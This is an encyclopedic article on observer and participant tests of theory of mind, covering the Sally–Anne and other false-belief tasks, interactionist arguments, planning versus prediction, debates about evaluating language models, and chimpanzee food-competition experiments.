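# Observer and Participant Tests of Theory of Mind

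## What a theory-of-mind test asks of the one tested

Theory of mind is the ability to understand and anticipate behaviour by attributing mental states, such as beliefs, desires and knowledge, to whoever is behaving. Other people cannot see someone's mental states and have to infer them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a woman searching through her purse. An onlooker sees only the searching, but assumes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in there.

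David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term "theory of mind" in 1978, in an article asking whether chimpanzees have one. Leslie (1994) summarises their meaning as the ability to predict, explain and interpret what agents do in terms of mental states. A bystander can do all of that, but people also use their understanding of other minds to console a friend or win an argument. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) complain in *Planning with Theory of Mind* that nearly every classic paper left out these uses. They compare this omission to valuing a theory of cooking mostly as a way to predict what the kitchen will send out.

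In most theory-of-mind tests, the person tested is an observer who hears a story or watches a scene, then says what a character will think or do. In other tests she is a participant who has to help, compete, coordinate or persuade, and she does well only if she takes account of what somebody else believes, knows or wants. Researchers disagree about whether success as an observer is good evidence of success as a participant. The question has become more pressing since large language models, the systems behind chatbots, began to pass the story tests.

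### The false-belief task

The best-known test is the false-belief task, which is meant to show whether someone can tell that another person believes something untrue and will act on it. The belief has to be untrue because someone can predict what a person with a true belief will do without thinking about the belief, a point that *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) traces to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators on Premack and Woodruff. Suppose a child knows that there is chocolate in a basket and expects a hungry man to look there. She may have thought about his beliefs, or only about where the chocolate is. These two ways of thinking lead to different predictions only when his belief is false.

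Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built this into an experiment for children in 1983. In one of their stories, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue box, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is away. When he comes back, the child being tested has to indicate where Maxi will look for it. According to the abstract, reproduced on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the three- to four-year-olds, 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds pointed to the original place in both of the stories they saw.

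Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the story in 1985 so that they could use it with autistic children, and theirs became the standard version:

1. The experimenter introduces two dolls, Sally and Anne, and checks that the child can tell them apart (the naming question).
2. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out.
3. Anne takes the marble out of the basket and puts it in her own box.
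4. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble (the belief question).
5. The experimenter asks where the marble really is (the reality question) and where it was at the beginning (the memory question).

The right answer to the belief question is the basket. The other questions are controls. A child who says "the box" may have lost track of the story, but if she knows where the marble is and where it used to be, forgetting cannot explain her answer. In the 1985 study, 23 of 27 typically developing children, 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome and 4 of 20 autistic children answered the belief question correctly.

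Controls like these catch only some of the other ways to fail. Bloom and German point out that the child must also work out that Sally could not have seen the switch, and must understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should*. They cite the false-photograph task, in which the experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene, and asks what the picture shows. Three-year-olds fail this task too, although nobody in it has a false belief. So failing the false-belief task is weak evidence that a young child lacks theory of mind. Understanding false belief is also only one part of the ability. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science places it fourth in a series of five tasks of increasing difficulty for Western children. It comes after understanding that people can want different things, believe different things and be ignorant of something, and before understanding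 that they can hide what they feel.

Bloom and German give a pass much more weight than a failure. How much weight a pass deserves depends on the other ways a child could have reached the answer "the basket".

### Role and demand

In the Sally–Anne task the child is an observer, since Sally will do the same thing whatever the child says. The experimenter also asks the child for a prediction. The test-taker's role and the kind of answer she must give are separate properties, though they are easily confused because they so often occur together. In a *spectatorial* test, she stands outside the situation and answers questions about the others in it or looks at them. In an *interactive* test, she takes part, and the right action depends on what another party believes, knows or wants. A *predictive* test requires a forecast of what someone will think or do.

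*An Advanced Test of Theory of Mind* (Happé, 1994) introduced the Strange Stories for autistic people who already passed simpler tasks. The person tested is an observer, but explains what a character has already said instead of predicting what someone will do. There are 24 stories, two for each of twelve situations such as a white lie, sarcasm, a misunderstanding or a double bluff. In one, Anna breaks a vase and tells her mother that the dog did it. The experimenter asks "Was it true, what X said?" to check comprehension, rereading the story if necessary, and then asks "Why did X say that?"

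The person tested is still explaining the situation from outside. Byom and Mutlu (2013), in *Theory of mind*, class the stories among "third-person" methods and note that people taking such tests generally have ample time and don't have to reply as if they were in the situation themselves. They suspect that such tests therefore overestimate people's everyday ability. Someone who can explain why Peter praised his aunt's hideous hat might not know what to say if she asked them about it.

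An observer may not have to answer a question. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) describe tests in which infants simply watch a scene while researchers measure whether they look longer when a character acts against her false belief, or whether they look ahead to the place where that belief should lead her to search. Observers can also be asked about more than where someone will go. Wimmer and Perner also told children that the character wanted to mislead a rival, or to inform a friend, about where the object was. A character who wrongly thinks the object is still in the old place will send his friend there and send his rival to the new place, where it really is. The children had to reason about how one person would change another's belief, but they did not have to change anyone's belief themselves. Those who had answered the search question correctly got this right 85% of the time.

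Participants can face the same range of demands. Byom and Mutlu describe a brain-imaging study by Ramnani and Miall in which the colour of a symbol showed whether the volunteer, a partner or a computer should press a button. The volunteer had to anticipate the partner's turn in their shared task. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviews more demanding tests for children. In the "active helping" test, an adult struggles to open one of two locked boxes to get a toy, and the child must decide which box to unlock. In persuasion tests, the child picks the argument that suits a particular listener's beliefs and preferences.

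| Demand | Observer | Participant |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Sally–Anne task | Ramnani and Miall's shared button-pressing |
| Explain | Happé's Strange Stories | (none) |
| Act on a belief | (none) | Active helping with two locked boxes |
| Change a belief | Wimmer and Perner's question about misleading a rival | Children's choice of argument for a listener |

An observer can say what a character ought to do, but by definition she has no move of her own to make. In the familiar participant tests, players are not asked to explain their opponents' actions. This is more a matter of custom than of definition, since an experimenter could stop a game and ask a player why her opponent made a particular move.

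### One marble, four questions

The Sally story can illustrate all four demands and how a child might meet each one by following a simple rule, without any concept of belief.

The correct answer to "Where will Sally look?" is "in the basket." Ho and colleagues describe a version with adults, in which Harold wants lunch from a food truck that has moved since he last saw it, and his friend Grace has to say where he will go. Grace could reason about what Harold believes, or she could have noticed over the months that he always goes to the last place he saw the truck. Similarly, the rule that people look for things where they last saw them is enough to predict where Sally will look. The rule works just as well if "saw" means only that their eyes were open and pointing that way, so it doesn't depend on treating seeing as a mental state.

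People can explain why Sally looked in the basket without mentioning belief, although the question seems to demand it. They can say "because she put the marble there" instead of "because she thinks the marble is there". Moore and colleagues credit the Strange Stories with measuring causal understanding on the ground that people must cite mental states to succeed, but Happé also accepted physical explanations where they fitted. One accepted answer was that a boy called a dog an elephant because "the dog is big like an elephant". Typically developing children averaged 21.0 correct answers out of 24, of which 4.4 were physical explanations.

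A child could also say "because she thinks it's there" to explain any search. Happé found similar stock phrases among six autistic participants who had failed the false-belief tasks. One of them explained 15 of the 24 stories by saying that the character was having a joke, which was right for the joke stories and wrong for the lies. Happé suggests that such phrases may explain why this group averaged about five acceptable mental-state answers.

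*You and Sally both want the marble. What do you do?* Sally did not see Anne move it to the box, so you can let her go to the basket and take the marble while her back is turned. Running to the box would show her where it is. If she had seen the move, you would need to reach the box before her. But you can often win just by going where the marble is, without considering Sally. A careful experimenter would therefore design the contest so that hurrying wins when Sally saw the move and waiting wins when she did not. You could still win by following a slightly longer rule: hurry if Sally was in the room when the marble moved, and otherwise wait.

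In its discussion of "smart behaviour reading", *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* describes an experiment by Hare and colleagues in which a low-ranking chimpanzee preferred to approach food that a dominant one had not seen being hidden. The low-ranking chimpanzee was a participant because it could gain or lose the food. It might have been keeping track of what its rival knew, or it might have learned to avoid food that a dominant animal had been facing.

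Suppose a child is asked what to tell Sally to get her to open the box. The child could say "Your marble is in the box," which changes Sally's belief and leads her to open the box because she wants the marble. But the child might say this only because naming a place together with something nice has sent people to that place before. Ho and colleagues call this habit, meaning that someone chooses whatever has worked in the past without any model of what will follow. In their example, Grace keeps using a turn of phrase because Harold smiles when she does. The child could also say "Please open the box," which might work just as well if Sally is obliging, whatever she believes about the marble.

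Taking part therefore does not rule out the use of simple rules, and it can even help someone learn them. A player who wins or loses a marble after every round gets the kind of feedback that forms habits, whereas Happé's participants heard the same encouragement whether they were right or wrong.

The objection applies to any attribution of belief. Nobody observes a belief, so anyone who attributes one must infer it from something observable, such as where Sally was when the marble moved, and use it to predict something observable, such as where she goes next. A rule could always link the first observation directly to the second, without any reference to belief. A 2024 study, *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, concedes that non-verbal tests usually cannot settle whether an animal is attributing a mental state or using such a rule. Its example of a rule is that someone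 will approach an object if her eyes are open and her body is turned towards it. Moore and colleagues would call using this rule *associative* understanding, which means knowing which cues go with which behaviour. *Causal* understanding means knowing which mental states produce the behaviour and what would happen if they changed.

The objection is harder to sustain when the situations vary. The rule about where people last saw things applies mainly to stories in which an object changes place, as Buttelmann and colleagues (2014) observe. It doesn't help with a sweet tube that turns out to hold a pencil. A new rule can always be added (people expect tubes to hold what the picture shows), but each new kind of case needs another rule, whereas the same idea of belief covers them all. Ho and colleagues make a similar point about Grace, who might know from experience how Harold will react to an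 empty parking lot, but not how he will react to finding a gorilla in it.

Happé's results most likely mean that false-belief tasks and the Strange Stories draw on the same real ability, and that the false-belief tasks, which are easier, overstate it. Some researchers had proposed that autistic people who passed false-belief tasks were "hacking out" a solution that might work on similar puzzles but would fail them in life. If that fully explained their success, their scores on those tasks should have been a poor guide to their scores on the Strange Stories, which are very different. But the six autistic participants who failed the false-belief tasks averaged 7.5 out of 24 on the stories, the six who passed only the basic tasks averaged 12.8, and the six who also passed tasks about what one person thinks another person thinks averaged 20.0. Every member of that last group still gave at least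 one wrong mental-state explanation, such as that a sarcastic mother spoke as she did "not to shock her daughter", while none of the ten typical adults did. The groups were tiny, and the typical adults were probably cleverer on average than the autistic participants.

### Rival vocabularies

Researchers use several sets of terms for these differences, and the sets do not correspond neatly. In the table, "predictive" refers to the top row, "spectatorial" to the observer column and "interactive" to the participant column. *Planning* theory of mind means using an understanding of how mental states cause behaviour to choose actions that change another's mind or conduct. Tests of it belong in the bottom-right cell, but a child who passes one by habit has not shown planning theory of mind, because the term covers how she chose her words as well as what they achieved.

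Riemer and colleagues, who study language models as players of games, distinguish *literal* theory of mind, predicting another agent's behaviour or mental states, from *functional* theory of mind, adapting one's own actions well to a particular partner. The literal kind covers the whole top row, since participants can also predict a partner's next move during a game. Testing functional theory of mind requires a participant.

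"Explicit" is the easiest of these words to misread. In child research, including the work of Oktay-Gür, Schulz and Rakoczy, an explicit task is one in which the child makes a spoken prediction rather than revealing an expectation by looking or interacting. In SimpleToM, a set of test stories for language models that Yuling Gu and colleagues released in 2024, the explicit question is what a character knows, and the *applied* questions are what she will do and whether her behavior was reasonable. "Where will Sally look?" is therefore the standard explicit question in child research but would be an applied question in SimpleToM. Despite the name, a model answering an applied question is still an observer, because it is using one fact about a story to answer another question about the same story. SimpleToM's applied questions are therefore observer tests, like the Sally–Anne task.

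## Arguments that acting on beliefs takes more than predicting them

People often merge two arguments for the view that a good observer may make a poor participant. Interactionists, most of them philosophers, argue that people understand one another differently when they interact than when one only observes the other. Ho and colleagues argue that changing what someone does is harder than predicting it and takes a different kind of knowledge. One can accept either argument and reject the other, since interacting and planning often happen separately. A man who spends a week writing a letter to win over a stranger is planning without interacting. Two friends who fall into step as they walk are interacting, but neither has planned it.

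### Understanding people by dealing with them

Interactionists reject two established accounts of how people work out what others are thinking. Overgaard and Michael (2015), in *The Interactive Turn in Social Cognition Research*, illustrate both with the example of an acquaintance who has just suffered an injustice and is flushed and frowning. Theory theorists hold that you conclude she is angry by applying general knowledge about minds, such as that injustice tends to anger people. Simulation theorists hold that you imagine how you would feel in her place and attribute that feeling to her.

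Hutto (2004), in *The limits of spectatorial folk psychology*, objects to the assumption that people normally stand at a "theoretical remove" from one another and ascribe mental states in order to predict, explain and control behaviour. He defends a "second-personal" approach, which builds on the idea that people's primary dealings with each other are a kind of embodied practice. Gallagher (2001), in *The practice of mind*, had already argued that the practical, bodily ways in which infants relate to other people remain the main way adults understand whoever they are dealing with, and are not just a first step towards theory of mind. He calls this position interaction theory, and in *Inference or interaction* he defends it as an alternative to both established accounts. According to Gallagher, you can usually see an acquaintance's anger in her frown without having to infer it, just as you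 see your car without first seeing a red shape and then identifying it as your car.

In *Toward a second-person neuroscience*, Schilbach, Timmermans and colleagues (2013) applied the argument to brain research. They criticized the field for relying on "isolation paradigms", experiments in which people watch others or think about their minds without interacting with them. Such experiments can also leave out emotional engagement. Engagement and interaction can occur separately, as when a moving film engages a viewer's emotions, or when someone hastily buying a bus ticket interacts with the cashier without much emotion. Schilbach and colleagues claim that understanding others is "fundamentally different" when people are emotionally engaged, and also when they interact.

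Interactionists argue that taking part should matter because a participant can provoke reactions and learn from them, and because her own feelings about the encounter may tell her something about it. Bohl and van den Bos (2012), in *Toward an integrative account of social cognition*, observe that the established accounts can explain how someone recognises another person's anger, but not how she becomes afraid as a result.

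The most radical interactionists hold that some of this understanding consists in the interaction between two people and belongs to neither of them. Hanne De Jaegher, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Gallagher based this claim on an experiment by Auvray and colleagues. Two blindfolded people each slid a cursor along the same virtual line and felt a tap on the finger whenever it met the other person's cursor, a stationary object, or a "shadow" that copied the other cursor's movements at a fixed distance. They had to click when they thought they had met the other person. In any single encounter, they were as likely to click on the shadow as on the real cursor, but most of their clicks were correct because the two cursors met more often than a cursor met a shadow. Both players felt a tap only when the cursors met, and those encounters were more stable.

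Overgaard and Michael answer that the interaction gave the players more chances to be right without helping them judge. The players could have followed the rule that anything that moves is the other person. Electric shocks for straying too far from the other cursor would also have produced more correct clicks, but it would be absurd to count the shocks as part of the players' understanding. In a later version by Lenay and Stewart, each kind of object made its own sound, and players learned to tell the person from the shadow. Overgaard and Michael accept that the interaction was part of how the players did this, but each player still had to make sense of the sounds.

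### What onlookers can understand

In a commentary published with Schilbach and colleagues' article, Overgaard and Krueger argue that if people can perceive another person's state of mind only by interacting, a diner who sees that a stranger across the restaurant is happy refutes the theory. If people can do this without interacting, then watching is also a way of understanding others. Schilbach and colleagues reply that they never considered interaction the only way. They say that observer experiments "need to be complemented", and still hold that engagement with others comes first in a child's development. They also warn researchers not to draw conclusions about how people interact from measurements taken outside an interaction.

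That warning is reasonable, but it is much weaker than the claim that understanding differs in kind, which is hard to test. In another commentary, Redcay, Rice and Saxe point out that a live partner calls for responses, may demand more attention, and often looks different from the person in an observer experiment. Any of these could explain a difference between taking part and watching. When they compared a live video link with recordings, they found largely the same brain regions active in both, some more strongly in the live condition. Schönherr and Westra, in *Beyond ‘Interaction’*, argue that researchers' current notion of interaction is too confused to help make experiments more lifelike.

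Ordinary false-belief tasks are also evidence against the strongest interactionist claims, since most children aged five or older pass them as onlookers. Overgaard and Michael, who make this point, accept that taking part often helps, but not that it always does. For example, a bystander to a heated argument may notice that one person is sad before the other participant does.

Interactions also differ in how much thought they require. A diner can deal with a waiter by knowing what waiters do, without considering what this one believes or wants. On a first date, people constantly look for signs that the other person is bored, upset or enjoying the evening, and they can't easily keep asking. Putting someone into an interaction is therefore not enough to test her theory of mind, because the interaction may require no more thought about the other person's mind than ordering from a waiter does.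 Bohl and van den Bos suspect that interactionists pay too much attention to smooth, honest and cooperative encounters. People probably need to work out each other's thoughts more when they compete, quarrel or misunderstand each other.

In *Limited engagements and narrative extensions*, Hutto himself accepts that accounts based on interaction cannot explain how people make sense of one another's reasons for acting. He thinks children learn to do this through stories about people who act for reasons. If he is right, listening to stories gives children much the same skill that story tests measure.

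### Predicting and intervening

Ho and colleagues argue that changing what someone does takes causal knowledge that predicting it does not require. Their argument does not depend on bodies, feelings or live encounters. In their food-truck example, Grace now wants Harold to find the Lebanese truck, which he thinks is in the north lot but is actually in the south lot. She can predict where he will go from anything that regularly accompanies his choice. To change where he goes, she has to know what would happen if she altered something, and a good predictor may not help with that. For example, an alarm clock may predict the delivery of the newspaper, but setting the alarm earlier won't bring the paper sooner.

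Harold's choice of door could mislead Grace. Suppose she has watched him on 100 lunchtimes. He always walked to the lot where he believed the truck was, and he usually left the building by the door on that side, such as the south door for the south lot.

| What Harold believed | Where he went | Left by the south door | Left by the north door |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck is in the south lot | South lot | 45 days | 5 days |
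| The truck is in the north lot | North lot | 5 days | 45 days |

Harold used the south door on 50 days and went to the south lot on 45 of them. The door is therefore a good predictor:

P(south lot | south door) = 45/50 = 0.9

Now suppose that Grace locks the north door, so that Harold has to use the south door every day. His beliefs stay as they were. He still goes to the south lot only on the days when he believes the truck is there, which is half of them:

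P(south lot | do(south door)) = 0.5

The "do" marks something Grace brings about rather than observes. Locking the door has no effect on where Harold goes, because he went south on 50 days out of 100 anyway. The door and his destination are correlated only because his belief causes both. If Grace gets him to look out of a window and see the truck in the south lot, she changes his belief, and he goes south every time.

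Ho and colleagues go too far in concluding that models which record only associations are unsuitable for choosing actions. Such models can be enough for a participant who needs to predict someone else's behaviour and adapt to it, without trying to change it. If Grace only wants to eat with Harold, she can watch which door he uses and go to the lot on that side, and she will find him on 90 days out of 100. Such models are not enough for a participant who wants to influence someone's behaviour in a way she has not tried before.

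Even if Grace knows that she has to change Harold's belief, she still needs to find a way to do it. A forecaster can start from what she sees and work out what is likely to follow, but a planner usually wants something that would not otherwise happen, so she has to search for an action that would bring it about. Grace could send an email, show Harold a photograph, pay him to go south or claim that there is a gorilla in the south lot. She then has to compare these options while keeping them all in mind. Ho and colleagues add the condition that their officemate Luke must not find out where the truck is, so Grace cannot simply announce the truth. Instead, she says that there are free T-shirts in the south lot, because she knows that Harold would want one and Luke would not. News about T-shirts does not normally lead anyone to a food truck, so she would be unlikely to arrive at this plan through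 past associations.

Ho and colleagues argue that such a search is feasible only if Grace's model of Harold is abstract and structured. An abstract model can include Harold's desire for Lebanese food without specifying how much he wants it or which dish he prefers. In a structured model, his beliefs and desires are separate parts, which she can change one at a time. She could correct his belief about the truck, or feed him pizza so that he no longer wants to go there. The structure also lets her divide the problem. To make Harold happy she must get him to the truck, and to get him there she must change what he believes.

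Teaching is one of the everyday examples used in these arguments. Someone crossing a grid of coloured squares only has to avoid the ones that carry a penalty. To show a learner that the purple squares carry the penalty, she has to act in a way that will lead the learner to that conclusion. Speakers plan in a similar way. If Harold asks Grace whether she likes Lebanese food and she doesn't, calling it "excellent" would be untrue and calling it "terrible" might hurt him, so she says "not bad".

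Cheering someone up also takes more than predicting how they will feel. Grace can predict that Harold will be disappointed when he finds the north lot empty, but that doesn't tell her what would make him feel better. People also make others feel worse on purpose, to motivate or punish them. When managing impressions, they may care more about seeming competent than warm, or the reverse. Some will pay to punish a wrongdoer if it makes them look unselfish. Even preschool children adjust their behaviour to what their audience knows.

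### What a successful intervention shows

Planning a new way to influence someone requires a causal model, but succeeding in influencing someone does not show that a person has one. Ho and colleagues list as an open question how to tell whether a successful intervention came from theory of mind or habit. They think habit probably accounts for much of how people influence each other daily. Grace may have to plan the first time she directs Harold to the truck, but if she does it every day, she will soon do it out of habit.

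A child might also succeed by luck. Ho and colleagues admit that existing tasks offer only a narrow range of actions, and a child who guesses between two arguments will pick the right one half the time.

Or Grace might have a causal model that leaves out the mind. She might have learned by trial that showing Harold the truck makes him walk to it, without any idea that a belief comes in between. One success cannot rule this out, but success on many different problems can make it implausible. Suppose there are five ways to let Harold know where the truck is, and four things that depend on his knowing: where he walks, what he tells a hungry colleague, whether he brings a sandwich and whether the sight of the truck surprises him. Grace may have to learn 20 separate connections without the idea of belief, but only nine with it, five leading to the belief and four leading from it.

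An experimenter can test for habit more directly, because habits persist even when people no longer want the result. She could ask Grace to keep Harold away from the truck. If Grace were acting from habit, she would keep pointing to the window, whereas a planner would draw the blind. An unfamiliar condition, such as keeping the secret from Luke, is also a good test, provided that Grace gets only one attempt so that she cannot learn from the results.

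An onlooker can show causal understanding too. An experimenter could ask her whether making Harold use the south door would get him to the truck, and if she relied on the correlation, she would say yes. This is still an observer test, but it is more demanding than asking where Harold will go. She doesn't have to come up with an action, because the question gives her one to judge. Only a participant has to think of the window or the T-shirts.

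The search also makes failure harder to interpret. Grace might understand Harold perfectly but never think of T-shirts. Ho and colleagues say that planning is slow and that people plan worse when they have other things to keep in mind. A participant who fails may therefore lack time, memory or imagination, much as a three-year-old may fail the Sally–Anne task for reasons that have little to do with understanding belief.

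### Capability or mechanism

Whether it matters how Grace succeeded depends on what "theory of mind" means. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, use the term for a capability. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, which is the reward that a player loses by comparison with the best possible play against the same partner. Over *T* rounds it is

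regret = Σ (r\*ₜ − rₜ), summed from t = 1 to T

where rₜ is the player's reward in round *t* and r\*ₜ is what the best possible play would have earned. Nothing in the formula refers to how the player chose her moves. Against an opponent who always plays rock, someone who always plays paper has no regret, whether she has worked out that he is stubborn or just repeats what won last time. Riemer and colleagues take the same view of prediction. A player can forecast her opponent perfectly from something that merely happens to vary with what he is really considering.

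Riemer and colleagues argue that requiring an explicit model of the other mind would make sense only if some behaviour were impossible without one. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, some methods use a model of what will follow from each action, and others learn only which actions bring rewards. They point out that both kinds of method can produce the same behaviour.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, are more interested in the mechanism. They distinguish three things that people may mean when they say that a language model has theory of mind:

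1. It gives the same answers as people about mental states.
2. It also reaches them by the same computation.
3. That computation is also theory-like, meaning that it uses a model of how mental states produce actions and works backwards from the action to the mental state.

Each claim includes the one before it. Hu and colleagues compare the first two to multiplication, where someone can get the right products from a lookup table without knowing how to multiply. They also imagine an engineer who hears that animals and children show self-recognition by touching a red dot on their forehead when they see it in a mirror. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot. The robot passes the test, but this doesn't show that it recognises itself, or that the test is worthless for children.

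The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Riemer and colleagues' point about reinforcement learning concerns which behaviours a system could produce, not how much experience it would need to learn them. A lookup table can contain every product of two whole numbers from 1 to 100, but someone has to fill in 10,000 entries, and the table is no help with 101 × 7. Habits could likewise serve Grace as well as plans in every situation she has practised, but not in the new one that calls for a lie about T-shirts. The mechanism therefore matters even to someone who cares only about capability, because it affects how well the capability will carry over to new situations.

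Behaviour in new situations also gives the best evidence about the mechanism. Hu and colleagues recommend tests such as the AGENT benchmark. In one case, a model trains on scenes where a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. The test scenes then show a character going through a hole in a barrier instead of walking around it. A model that had learned only about bridges and pits would have no basis for an answer.

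A test of this kind still shows only how a system understands others, not whether it uses that understanding when it acts. Ho and colleagues think that people use a single causal model of the mind for both prediction and planning. If so, a person who predicts well with that model already has much of the knowledge needed to intervene. Riemer and colleagues say that researchers take this consistency between prediction and action for granted in humans but cannot do so with language models. In their experiments, some models predicted an opponent's moves well and then failed to exploit them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of language models that act as agents, calls this the "knowing-doing gap". A language model could work out a partner's beliefs exactly as a person would and still choose its own moves without using them.

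## Experiments with animals

Experimenters can't ask a chimpanzee where Sally will look for her marble, so they have to judge its theory of mind from what it chooses, where it looks or what it does to get food. Their conclusions about apes have changed several times, usually because they changed the test.

### From watching films to competing for food

The first chimpanzee to take a theory of mind test took it as an observer. Premack and Woodruff (1978) showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old who had spent most of her life in laboratory studies, four short films of a man in a cage struggling to reach some bananas. In one film the bananas hung too high, and in another a box loaded with cement blocks was in his way. The trainer paused each film, gave Sarah two photographs and left the room. One photograph showed the solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. Sarah chose the solution on 21 of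 24 trials, and all three errors involved the cement blocks. In a second series, she matched a key to a man locked in a cage and a burning paper wick to a man shivering beside a broken heater. When the choices were harder, such as intact, twisted and broken keys, she made one mistake in twelve trials.

Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah understood what the man wanted and assumed that he knew how to get it. They admitted that she might instead have been completing a familiar sequence of events, since she had often watched her trainers light the heater. They got better evidence by changing the actor. When Keith, her favourite trainer, was in the film, Sarah chose the good outcome 8 times out of 8. When the actor was a man she didn't seem to like, she chose it only 2 times out of 8, and otherwise chose pictures such as one of him falling over the box. She was therefore not just completing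 sequences, or choosing what she would have done herself. But the difference between the actors also makes it unclear whether she was predicting what the actor would do or choosing what she wanted to happen to him. The films also did not test whether she understood false belief, because nobody in them was mistaken about where anything was.

In 1979 Woodruff and Premack tested chimpanzees as participants. Each chimpanzee knew where some food was, but the trainer did not. A cooperative trainer would share the food, while a competitive one, who wore a mask, would keep it. Only two of the chimpanzees learned not to show the masked trainer the right place, and they needed dozens of trials. By then, they may simply have learned that they didn't get the food when they pointed to it in front of someone in a mask.

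Chimpanzees did badly in other participant tests too. In 1996 Povinelli and Eddy let young chimpanzees beg from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. The chimpanzees preferred a person facing them to one with her back turned, but begged just as readily from someone with a bucket over her head as from someone without one. In another study by Povinelli's group, chimpanzees came to prefer asking a person who had watched someone hide the food over one who had not, but only after scores of trials with feedback. A second group of chimpanzees did not show the preference.

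Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello suspected that the problem with earlier experiments was the helpful human. Chimpanzees usually compete for food that one animal can keep for itself, so they may not understand why anyone would help them find it. *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (Hare, Call et al., 2000) therefore tested a low-ranking chimpanzee in competition with a dominant one. The two waited in rooms on opposite sides of a third room, which contained two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. Subordinates tended to go for the piece only they could see, even when they had a head start and had to choose before the dominant came in.

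Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, used the same rooms to study knowledge. They now put one piece of fruit on the subordinate's side of one of two barriers, where the dominant could never see it at the moment of choice. The subordinate always watched them do this and could see whether the dominant's door was open. They compared three situations:

- *Informed:* the dominant saw where the fruit ended up.
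- *Uninformed:* the dominant's door was shut while the experimenter placed the fruit.
- *Misinformed:* the dominant saw the experimenter place the fruit, but her door was shut when he moved it behind the other barrier.

Nine subordinates took part, in 33 pairings with dominants. Eight of them got more fruit when the dominant was uninformed than when she was informed, and also more when she was misinformed than when she was informed. The ninth showed no difference in either comparison. In a second experiment, the dominant who had watched was sometimes replaced by another who had not. Seven of eight subordinates got more fruit against the replacement than against the dominant who had watched, and the eighth did equally well against both.

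The amount of fruit a subordinate obtains is a poor measure of her understanding, because a dominant who knows where the fruit is can go straight there and take it. How often subordinates held back is a better measure, because they had to decide before the dominant came in. They held back more from an informed dominant than from an uninformed one, but this might be because a dominant looks threatening when she is watching food, whatever she knows. The misinformed condition is a better test, because the dominant had watched in that condition too. Six of seven subordinates held back less when she was misinformed, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Hare and colleagues offered two pieces of fruit and let the dominant see only one of them being hidden, subordinates showed no clear preference for the other, which the researchers attributed to the altered competition.

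Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, made a similar complaint about the 2000 study. They repeated it with seven chimpanzees, and subordinates again ended up with more hidden than visible food, but this was because the dominant usually took the visible piece and left the other. The subordinates did not usually reach for the hidden piece first. In the first of these barrier tests, the subordinate reached first for the hidden piece more often in 4 of the 19 pairings, and for the visible piece more often in 8.

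In *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation* (2007), Braeuer, Call and Tomasello replied that the result depends on the size of the testing space. With more room between the pieces of food, a new group of chimpanzees did target the hidden piece. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli had set the pieces closer together than in the original study, partly because an early draft had given them the wrong distance.

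Chimpanzees took part in both the begging and the competitive experiments, so the contrast between the two is not one between observers and participants. In an especially direct comparison (Herrmann, 2006), chimpanzees failed to find food when a helpful person pointed to its container, but the same chimpanzees knew where to look when a competitor reached unsuccessfully for the container. They were participants both times and saw much the same arm movement.

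### Testing apes for false belief

In 1999, Call and Tomasello devised a nonverbal false-belief task. One adult hid a reward in one of two identical containers while a second adult watched, and the second adult then marked the container she thought held it. In the crucial trials, she left and the first adult swapped the containers. She marked the wrong one when she returned, so a participant who understood her mistake would choose the other. Of the 28 four- and five-year-old children tested, the five-year-olds passed readily, and children who passed also tended to pass a spoken false-belief task. None of the seven apes (chimpanzees and orangutans) passed, although they could follow the marker and ignored it when they had seen for themselves that it was wrong.

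The previous experiment also used a helpful human, so *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe* (Kaminski, Call and Tomasello, 2008) used a competitive game instead. A subject and a competitor sat on opposite sides of a table and took turns choosing from three buckets. In the first study, two of the buckets held a reward. The subject saw the experimenter fill both, but the competitor saw her fill only one. If the competitor chooses first, he will probably take the reward he knows about, so the subject should choose the other one, even though she cannot see what he chose. If the subject chooses first, either reward is a good choice.

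Ten chimpanzees played 12 rounds in each order. When they chose second, they took the reward that only they knew about 62 times and the one that both players knew about 43 times. When they chose first, the counts were 57 and 58. On the remaining rounds they picked the empty bucket. The difference between the two orders was small but significant in Kaminski and colleagues' main comparison, which left out the empty-bucket rounds. The twelve six-year-olds shifted much more, taking the reward that only they knew about on 100 of 144 rounds when they chose second and on 55 when they chose first.

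The second study was a test of false belief, with one good reward in the three buckets and a poorer but safe one beside the subject. Both players saw the experimenter put the good reward in a bucket. She then lifted it out and either put it back or moved it to another bucket, sometimes while a screen blocked the competitor's view. The competitor always chose first, and again the subject could not see his choice. If he acted on his beliefs, the good reward should still have been there in only one of the four cases:

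| | Competitor saw the last step | Competitor did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward put back in the same bucket | Gone | Gone |
| Reward moved to another bucket | Gone | Still there |

The 8 chimpanzees went for the good reward more often when the competitor had missed the last step, whether or not the reward had moved. They seem to have treated him as ignorant, without realizing that he would still find the reward if it was back where he had left it. The 20 six-year-olds did take into account whether the reward had moved. The 20 three-year-olds ignored what the competitor had seen.

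Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand goals, perception and knowledge, but that there was no evidence that they understand false beliefs. The chimpanzees' failure is also hard to reconcile with the idea that they rely on the rule that others look for things where they last saw them, since that rule would have been enough to pass.

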